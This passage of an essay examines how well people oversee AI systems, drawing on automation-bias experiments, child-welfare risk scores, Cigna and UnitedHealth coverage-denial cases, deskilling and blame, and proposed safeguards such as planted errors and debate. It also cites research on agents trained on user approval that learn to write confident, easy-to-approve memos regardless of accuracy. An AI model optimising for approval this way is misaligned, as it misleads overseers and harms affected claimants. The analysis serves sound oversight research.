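*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial from the same year in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with the model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases make a model look somewhat better than it is because someone has already selected the relevant facts, but the doctors with access to the model read the same cases.

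Doctors have made better use of AI more recently. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways of working, with the AI's opinion coming either first or second. Both improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither the doctors' judgment nor their cooperation with the system produced a clear advantage over the AI alone.

### Child-welfare staff who saw past a faulty score

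Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight that policies ask of them, but acknowledged that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of a screening tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how they did so. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Starting in August 2016, the tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which a worker could turn down only with a supervisor's approval.

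For a time, a fault gave the tool wrong information, often a zero where a family had a record. The staff saw the resulting scores without knowing about the fault. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff had done.

Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. They therefore rejected 43 percent of the wrong flags and fewer than 34 percent of the correct ones. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others.

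Those extra investigations seem to have been justified. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in the same range. These decisions are better evidence than agreement with a recalculated score, because the social workers had visited the families first. They are not conclusive, since the social workers may have shared the hotline staff's assumptions.

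The formula for yes-or-no decisions needs a known right answer, and a risk score doesn't supply one. Rejecting up to a third of the correct flags looks very bad under that formula, but "correct" here means only that the tool had calculated the score properly. The tool predicted outcomes such as whether a child would end up in foster care, and the county never expected staff to follow it every time. A family with a high score might already be getting help.

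De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they couldn't test what made the staff successful. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong. But the staff were trained and were making real decisions about children, which is a considerable advantage over asking paid volunteers to imagine a case.

A more recent randomised trial found that a similar tool helped children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave teams of child-protection workers a risk score for some reports and not for others. The trial had 4,681 observations. The teams usually had about five members, had to decide within minutes, and were free to ignore the score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in the group with the score, although the overall investigation rate didn't change.

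The workers didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through old records and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family's home. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The evidence for this is indirect and less certain than the trial's direct evidence that the tool improved workers' decisions, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

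### Why some reviewers catch more

The clearest difference between Allegheny and the less successful cases is that Allegheny's hotline staff had information independent of the tool. They could listen to the caller and open the county's records, so when the tool wrongly counted zero earlier reports, they could still see the real number. The welfare caseworker has no such advantage if she sees only what the agent put in the case file. Direct access to the payroll system would bring her closer to the Allegheny staff's position, if she had time to use it.

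*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A reviewer who was in the room, or who can play the recording, can compare the note with an excellent source. Even then, omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to remember something that isn't on the page.

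An AI can also mislead people by what it leaves out. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld its inaccurate predictions. When it did, clinicians treated 41 percent of the patients who didn't need treatment, about the same rate as clinicians without the system. But they failed to treat 42 percent of those who did need it, significantly more than without the system. Some may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. A caseworker could easily do the same with a memo that doesn't mention any doubt about the claimant's address.

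An AI's explanation of its own recommendation is a poor substitute for independent information. *From model failure to system harm* describes an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. The agent's reasons for stopping a benefit would have the same weakness, because they come from the agent that made the mistake.

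It is also not enough for the reviewer to have an opinion before seeing the recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's answer and let them revise their own. People changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a view they had held firmly, whether the AI was right or wrong. They could check the AI's answer only against the photograph. A caseworker who has spoken to the claimant has a further reason to stand by her own judgment.

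Expertise also helps, though less reliably. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still missed over half. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when output is harder to verify. The Allegheny staff had learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. An agency could lose that advantage if its staff stopped practising.

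Experience has to fit the task to help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew how to hire and lend, but their task was to guess how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes or how much borrowed money the stranger would return. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. This is a good reason not to apply the testers' 13.6 percent directly to experienced caseworkers. Their experience may help less, though, when the agent has already done the part of the job that calls for it.

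Feedback is a plausible third factor, but none of these studies compared reviewers who received it with reviewers who didn't. In follow-up interviews, the hiring and lending professionals complained that they couldn't tell how their own decisions or the AI's had turned out, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The welfare caseworker would hear about some of the wrong memos she approved, because claimants may appeal, but about almost none of the correct ones she rejected, because those claimants keep the money and have no reason to complain. That could teach her to reject more memos without making her better at choosing which ones.

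## How workload, targets, lost skill and blame affect reviewers

Caseworkers often have a queue to clear and a manager who counts their rejections, unlike most of the people in those experiments. Some are also out of practice or afraid of being blamed for a mistake. These conditions can lead to a poor review even when the reviewer is capable and the case file is complete. Two detailed examples come from the American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth. Neither company's software is an AI agent, and both companies deny the main accusations against them.

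### How many minutes does each case get?

An agency can work out how long its caseworkers will have for each memo before it switches the agent on. If *n* caseworkers each spend *h* hours a month on review, and the agent writes *v* memos a month, the average number of minutes per memo is:

60*nh* / *v*

Suppose the welfare agency has ten caseworkers, each with 78 hours a month for review after meetings, leave and phone calls. If the agent writes 10,000 memos a month, they have an average of 4.7 minutes for each. That might still be enough if most memos are simple and caseworkers save their time for the difficult ones. But if checking the payroll properly takes 20 minutes per memo, the agency needs 43 caseworkers, or it must limit the agent to 2,340 memos a month. The agent can write another thousand memos at very little cost, but reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours.

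The same arithmetic can be used to work out, from the number of decisions made, how much attention each one could have received. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna lists the conditions for which it will pay for certain tests and treatments. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

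That adds up to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if this doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, they would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

The 1.2-second average may also overstate the attention each patient got. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, so the average could be the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it. In that case, nobody looked at most of the claims individually.

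Cheap denials were part of the design, so understaffing doesn't fully explain this. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If a careful review cost more than that, the saving would disappear. An agency that buys an AI agent to save staff time could end up with a budget that likewise works only if review takes almost no time.

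Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In a 2025 court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could reverse the denial on appeal.

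This defence has some merit when a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, because comparing two codes is quick and a doctor who read the whole patient file might reach the same answer. But the codes can omit relevant facts. Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, and a vitamin D test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so most similar mistakes would never have reached a second doctor.

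Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. He held that Cigna couldn't read the promise as letting an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

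The judge dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had broken its duty to follow the plans and had violated a California rule, older than SB 1120, that only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The case is now mainly about who made the decisions, so Cigna could lose even if its list was right every time.

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and that the final arguments on that application be due in March 2027. When they filed it, no court had decided how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

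### A target of 1 percent at naviHealth

Reviewers who are short of time can check less, and a target also gives them a reason to prefer one answer. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home stays for people on Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run versions of the US public insurance for older people. Its software, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate things such as how long someone will need to stay.

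In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured medical staff to end payments "in lockstep" with software predictions, according to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) says managers allegedly told staff to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted number of days, and later within 1 percent. It adds that the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm when employees argued that a patient needed longer. According to STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, employees risked losing their jobs if they strayed from the predictions.

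One percent is an extraordinarily narrow margin. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, describe a patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. One percent of that is four hours, and nobody can forecast an elderly person's recovery to within four hours. Two days before the payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer qualified for cover. (Her insurer was another company that used naviHealth, not UnitedHealth.)

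STAT describes the 1 percent as an overall target, so managers may have applied it to a group of patients. Even then, a case manager with 20 such patients would have a total margin of only 3.3 days on 332 predicted days. One patient who needed an extra week would use up more than twice that margin, so the case manager could meet the target only by sending other patients home early. Giving one patient more time to recover would then mean giving others less, and no individual case file would reveal this.

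UnitedHealth Group rejects this account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), stating that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict to deny care. According to the company, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. If they can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the software.

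However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review each patient, although they make the final choice. The software can therefore influence when a patient first risks losing cover, even if a doctor makes every denial. This influence resembles the welfare agent's choice of a deadline.

According to the memorandum, about 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors in total, or about 12 coordinators per director. Without the number of referrals, it's impossible to calculate how long a director has for each patient.

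Patients' families and estates sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made decisions, as UnitedHealth had told its members they would. In September 2025, the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to that question, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

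The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) reveals more about how one might test a human review. It requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from the internal board that reviewed its AI, but not the software's source code or data. Unlike the code, the staff records could show whether anyone was penalized for departing from a prediction.

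The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as its software, so the software may not have caused the whole increase.

The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. On 1 September 2026, it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class. The target therefore remains an allegation, though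 it is detailed and rests on internal documents and employees' accounts.

### What it costs to disagree

Reviewers can face similar pressure even without a target. Because a memo already contains the reasons for approving it, an agency may ask caseworkers for reasons only when they reject one. This creates the imbalance DLA Piper warned about.

Suppose a caseworker would spend up to 30 minutes to stop a memo she knew was wrong. If she thinks a memo has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, she would spend up to about 12 minutes to stop it. If rejecting it takes 15 minutes longer than approving it, she will approve it, despite that chance of wrongly taking away someone's income. More generally, if rejecting a memo takes *d* extra minutes and she would spend up to *b* minutes to stop an error she was sure of, she rejects only when her estimate of the chance of error is above *d*/*b*. Cutting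 the extra time from 15 minutes to 3 lowers her threshold from 50 percent to 10 percent.

This is a simplification, because she should also consider the harm of rejecting a correct memo, and most people don't make such calculations at work. But it explains how a conscientious reviewer can approve memos she has real doubts about. The agency's records will contain her written reasons for rejecting a few memos, but not her doubts about the ones she approved.

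Asking for reasons in both cases, as Singapore's framework suggests for high-risk actions, would remove the difference. But in the office with 4.7 minutes per memo, five minutes of writing would exceed the time available for the whole review, so the caseworkers would probably start pasting in the agent's own reasons.

Reviewers sometimes disagree with a tool even when doing so takes extra work. The Allegheny hotline staff rejected many of the faulty tool's mistaken flags, although each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Their own information about the family may have made them more confident, and a supervisor who knew the work could quickly agree with them.

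### Losing the skill to review

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise machinery such as industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens. But the operator's skills fade without practice, and she gets less practice as the automation improves, so she is poorly prepared when she has to take over. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from running it by hand, which their successors may never acquire.

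The same could happen at the welfare agency. A caseworker who spent ten years calculating overpayments might see annual earnings of €9,600 and wonder whether the claimant had a summer job, but someone who joined after the agent arrived has only read finished calculations. The agency might notice no difference for several years, then lose most of its ability to review when the experienced staff retire.

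Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or compare explanations themselves. They lose track of what is happening and begin to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

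Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired caseworkers approve confident, easy-to-read memos more readily, the next version of the agent may write more of them, whether or not they are more accurate. This could happen without anyone at the software company intending it, simply because the company measures success by approvals.

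Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions for people to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first argument is less convincing for the welfare memo, which the caseworker can read and judge. But adapting takes practice and feedback, and she may get neither. They also reject the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because people need the same fading skills to use an explanation. A chart of monthly earnings is little help to a caseworker who no longer remembers how the agency treats seasonal work.

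This argument combines approval fatigue and skill loss, which an agency should treat separately. Approval fatigue sets in during a shift, and rest may cure it. Skill loss would develop over months, and a day off wouldn't reverse it. The tests on software testers are evidence of approval fatigue, but they don't show skill loss.

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the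 later ones. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points is worrying because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the study was observational. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, so some of the fall might come from doctors being busier. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to AI pointing things out, which would be easier to reverse.

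Later evidence hasn't settled whether working with AI erodes reviewers' skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's own reports of losing concentration while supervising agents, and early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures how many errors a reviewer catches before and after months of working with AI. The Allegheny staff still noticed wrong scores while using the tool daily, but they also kept taking the calls and looking up the records themselves, so they never stopped practising. The risk of losing skill is probably greater for caseworkers whose agent does the whole investigation.

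### The nearest person takes the blame

When a review fails, the person who signed the decision is easy to identify and can easily become a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, a person with limited control over it takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

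For example, in March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board identified the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

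The driver was clearly at fault, so a person can be a moral crumple zone without being innocent. But punishing the driver dealt with only part of the cause. Uber had assigned one person to watch for hours as a machine drove, usually well, and anyone doing that job would have found it hard to stay alert.

Blame doesn't always fall only on the reviewer whose name is on the decision. The letter denying payment for van Terheyden's blood test carried a medical director's signature, although Cigna's executives had designed the list and, according to a former official, its lawyers had approved the system. ProPublica named several of the doctors and reported how many claims each had denied. But the patients sued the company, as patients did in the UnitedHealth case, and asked the courts to examine how it had organised the work.

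### Who might owe the claimant compensation?

Suppose the welfare agency wrongly stops the claimant's benefit and demands €1,840 from her, and she loses her flat because she can't pay the rent. An appeal can restore the benefit but not the flat. In the EU, she could seek compensation from several parties, though none of the claims is easy.

The agency is the most obvious party to claim against. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation, and an organisation responsible for the data avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the harm. The claimant would have to show a breach, such as the use of inaccurate data about her earnings. National laws on the liability of public authorities may also help her, and they can protect the caseworker. In Germany, for example, the state normally pays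 for an official's breach of duty and can recover the money only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The caseworker might still face discipline, as the Detroit officers did after the false facial recognition match.

The software company is harder to hold liable because the claimant has no contract with it. She would usually have to prove that it was careless and that this caused her loss, using technical records she doesn't have. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI produced. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. That left these questions of proof to each country's law.

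The directive might not have helped this claimant anyway. According to its recitals, it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice, because a court could trace the harm to a human act. The caseworker's approval could therefore have kept the software company outside the directive and made her a moral crumple zone, even if she could not see that the agent had averaged the summer earnings over a year.

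The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for a defect without proving carelessness. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so the claimant couldn't use it to recover her lost benefit. She might have a claim if the episode caused a medically recognised psychological injury. The AI Act provides for fines but gives her no right to compensation. The agency might be able to recover its own costs from the software company if their contract allows it.

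### Does the fear of blame make reviewers careful?

Reviewers who may have to defend a decision have a reason to read the file first, so there is a reasonable case for holding them personally accountable. If the system were always blamed instead, reviewers could easily stop trying. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found some support for this in *Accountability and automation bias*, which used a simulated flight task. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors.

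This is a good argument for accountability, but it doesn't justify blaming only the reviewer. A caseworker can read more carefully if she expects questions about her decision, but she can't read a payroll record that nobody gave her, or take 20 minutes when her schedule allows 4.7. Accountability therefore helps only when the reviewer also has what Crootof and colleagues say she needs to be fairly held responsible, including information and time.

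Fear of blame can also make a caseworker defer to the agent more. If she approves a wrong memo, she can say that the agent recommended it and that her colleagues would have done the same. If she rejects a correct one and the agency keeps paying someone who doesn't qualify, the mistake is hers alone. She may then approve memos because she expects someone to examine her decisions. An agency could reduce this risk by treating both mistakes equally, but managers under pressure to recover overpayments may notice only the wrongly rejected memos.

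Reviewers also respond to what they are held accountable for. In the flight experiment, participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy. But employers can measure speed much more easily, and reviewers judged on speed have a good reason to work faster. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

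## Ways to strengthen or replace human review

The system already records how quickly caseworkers review memos, but measuring what share of the wrong memos they stop takes deliberate effort. The agency should measure this first, because otherwise it can't tell whether any other remedy has helped.

### Planted errors and rechecked approvals

The welfare agency could slip memos with known errors into the ordinary queue and count how many its caseworkers reject. Airports already do something similar with scanning software that can add a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener spots it.

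Suppose the agency plants 100 wrong memos over three months and caseworkers reject 60 of them. The estimated catch rate is 60 percent, and the usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.6 ± 0.096

or about 50 to 70 percent. That is precise enough to show that the caseworkers miss a lot. It wouldn't show that a training course had worked if they caught 66 of the next 100. Cutting the margin to five points would take about 370 planted memos. The test is also nearly useless for judging individuals. If ten caseworkers see ten planted memos each, one who catches six could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent.

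The interval accounts only for chance, and a bigger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. Suppose 50 of the memos contained a wrong sum and 50 left out a crucial record, and caseworkers caught 45 of the wrong sums but only 15 of the omissions. If nine in ten of the agent's real errors are omissions, the real catch rate is about 36 percent. The agency should therefore plant copies of errors found through successful appeals and audits, such as the summer wages that the agent averaged over a year. Even then, the test will leave out any kind of error that nobody has discovered yet.

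Planted errors must also be rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If every second memo on a training day is wrong, caseworkers will seem much better at catching errors than they are in their normal work. Spreading 100 memos with planted errors among the 30,000 that arrive in three months would hardly change how often caseworkers meet an error.

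Rechecking past decisions avoids these problems because the memos are real. Suppose caseworkers approve 9,600 of a month's 10,000 memos, and experienced staff reinvestigate 300 of the approvals, chosen at random. If 6 of the 300 are wrong, or 2 percent, then about 192 of all the approvals are probably wrong, though with only six errors in the sample the true number could be anywhere from about 90 to 410. If the staff also recheck the 400 rejections and find that 288 were justified, the estimated catch rate is 288 / (288 + 192), or 60 percent, and the false override rate is about 1.2 percent. A much lower catch rate here than in the planted test would suggest that the planted errors were too easy to catch.

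Staff who recheck cases will miss whatever the agent left out if they only reread the case file, so they need to request the payroll and sometimes phone the claimant. At an hour per case, 700 cases would take 700 hours, nearly as much as the 780 hours a month the ten caseworkers have for review. The agency could do this once a year, or recheck only a sample of the rejections too.

Planted cases also raise ethical problems. They should concern fictional claimants, so that nobody loses a payment if a caseworker approves one. They take time from real claimants, though only about eight hours for 100 memos at 4.7 minutes each. Caseworkers should know that the tests happen, but not which memos are tests, and should learn the answer straight after deciding, which would give them some of the feedback their job lacks. Punishing caseworkers for failing would probably teach them to reject more memos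 of every kind, so the agency needs to watch the false override rate too. It would also be unfair to mark someone down for missing an error that was invisible in the file, so VITAL's question of whether a reviewer could notice the problem has to come first.

### Deciding before reading the recommendation

One popular change is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's, so that the recommendation doesn't become their starting point. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others that slow people down, one by making them wait for an AI's suggestion and the other by making them ask for it. The 199 participants had to choose ingredients that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. The three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave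 the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

Professionals may react the same way. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful.

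This remedy can therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. Suppose the catch rate rose from 40 to 50 percent and the false override rate from 1 to 2 percent. If 500 of 10,000 memos were wrong, caseworkers would stop 50 more errors but reject 95 more correct memos. The change would still be worthwhile if wrongly stopping someone's benefit does at least twice as much harm as wrongly continuing it, but an agency that counted all errors equally would conclude that the change had failed.

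Reviewers may also abandon a judgment after recording it, since participants in Anthropic's trial often switched sides when the agent disagreed. The welfare caseworker also needs evidence to base her judgment on, but if she investigates every claimant herself before opening the memo, the agency gains almost nothing from having an agent. It would take less time for her to look at the payroll and answer one question, such as when the claimant earned the money, before she sees how the agent treated it.

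### The best case for each side

A memo that contains only reasons to stop payments gives the caseworker little help in finding reasons to continue them. The agency could have the agent write the strongest case for each option, or have a second agent argue for the claimant.

Research on debate gives this idea some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer difficult questions about a story they hadn't read. In some sessions, a single expert who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, two experts argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 74 percent of the time with one expert and 84 percent with two. Like the caseworker, they depended on someone else's account of evidence they couldn't fully see.

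Ten points is a useful gain, but those experts were people who had both read the whole story. If two agents have both looked no further than the annual tax record, they may never mention the monthly payroll. The remedy would work better if the agent arguing for the claimant could also request records, since it would be looking for an innocent explanation of the gap. A second case is easy to write, but reading it takes the caseworker's time, and a clever argument for a hopeless claim could lead her to reject a correct memo.

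The two cases also need to be equally appealing. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) built three AI advisers for each of 121 people and asked which one they would consult about everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, chosen 40 percent of the time, gave reasons that matched the person's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. That is encouraging if the agency wants caseworkers to consider a conclusion they might otherwise dismiss, but it also means an agent could make one side more attractive just by writing it in terms of, say, fairness to taxpayers. The participants chose advisers for personal problems, though, and didn't decide anyone's benefit claim.

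### Original records and reasons for agreeing

Giving the caseworker direct access to the payroll system addresses the memo's most serious weakness: the agent chose what went into it. The Allegheny hotline staff, who rejected many of a faulty tool's flags, could see family records that didn't come from the tool. Nobody tested the staff with and without those records, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

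The extra staffing is easier to estimate. A 20-minute payroll check for every memo would take 43 caseworkers instead of ten. More people would also have access to claimants' private data. The agency could save some time by having software automatically attach the monthly payroll to every memo, whether or not the agent considers it relevant.

If only rejections require written reasons, caseworkers may approve a doubtful memo to avoid the paperwork. Requiring reasons for approvals too addresses this, but those reasons may be worth little if they only repeat the agent's. It would be better to ask for a fact that isn't in the memo, such as the month in which the claimant's earnings were highest, because the caseworker can't copy the answer. If there isn't time for this, the agency can equalize the effort by making rejection as quick as approval.

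### Withholding advice on some cases

An agent could withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong, or the agency could withhold the agent's advice on random cases so that caseworkers keep practising.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which people made personal-finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, and others on only some. The advice was always sound, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when they received it on only some decisions, while people who didn't tended to accept less. The self-rated experts also found constant advice less persuasive over time, apparently because weighing it against their own judgment was tiring. Withholding some of the advice reduced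 that decline.

Higher acceptance improves review only if the advice is right. If the advice is wrong, the same effect could lower the catch rate, and Wolczynski and colleagues had no bad advice to test. Hiding bad advice can also do harm. In the earlier experiment, clinicians failed to treat more of the patients who needed treatment when the software hid its inaccurate predictions. If the welfare agent makes no recommendation, the screen should show that nobody has checked the case, so that the caseworker doesn't assume the record is clean.

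A simpler measure is to have reviewers investigate some cases without the agent's advice, to preserve their skill. If the agency handles 10,000 cases a month and a full investigation takes two hours, doing 1 percent of them this way would take 200 hours a month. No experiment shows that 1 percent is enough practice. Comparing these cases with the agent's would also show how well the reviewers and the agent each perform alone.

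Reviewers may prefer checking selected decisions to checking all of them. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some focused on the answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a reason not to design review around what staff prefer. The workshops collected opinions and didn't measure whether any approach caught more errors.

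In group discussions, the participants also asked to know clearly what they were responsible for, to understand something of how the AI works, to contribute meaningfully to the result and to have contact with other reviewers. Such contact would be easy to arrange at the welfare agency. If three caseworkers each rejected a memo for the same payroll error, they would learn from talking over lunch that the agent has a fault.

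### Software that checks the agent

An automated check doesn't get tired, so it can outperform a person who has already reviewed dozens of requests that afternoon. In the study of software testers, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of the check worked and where it failed.

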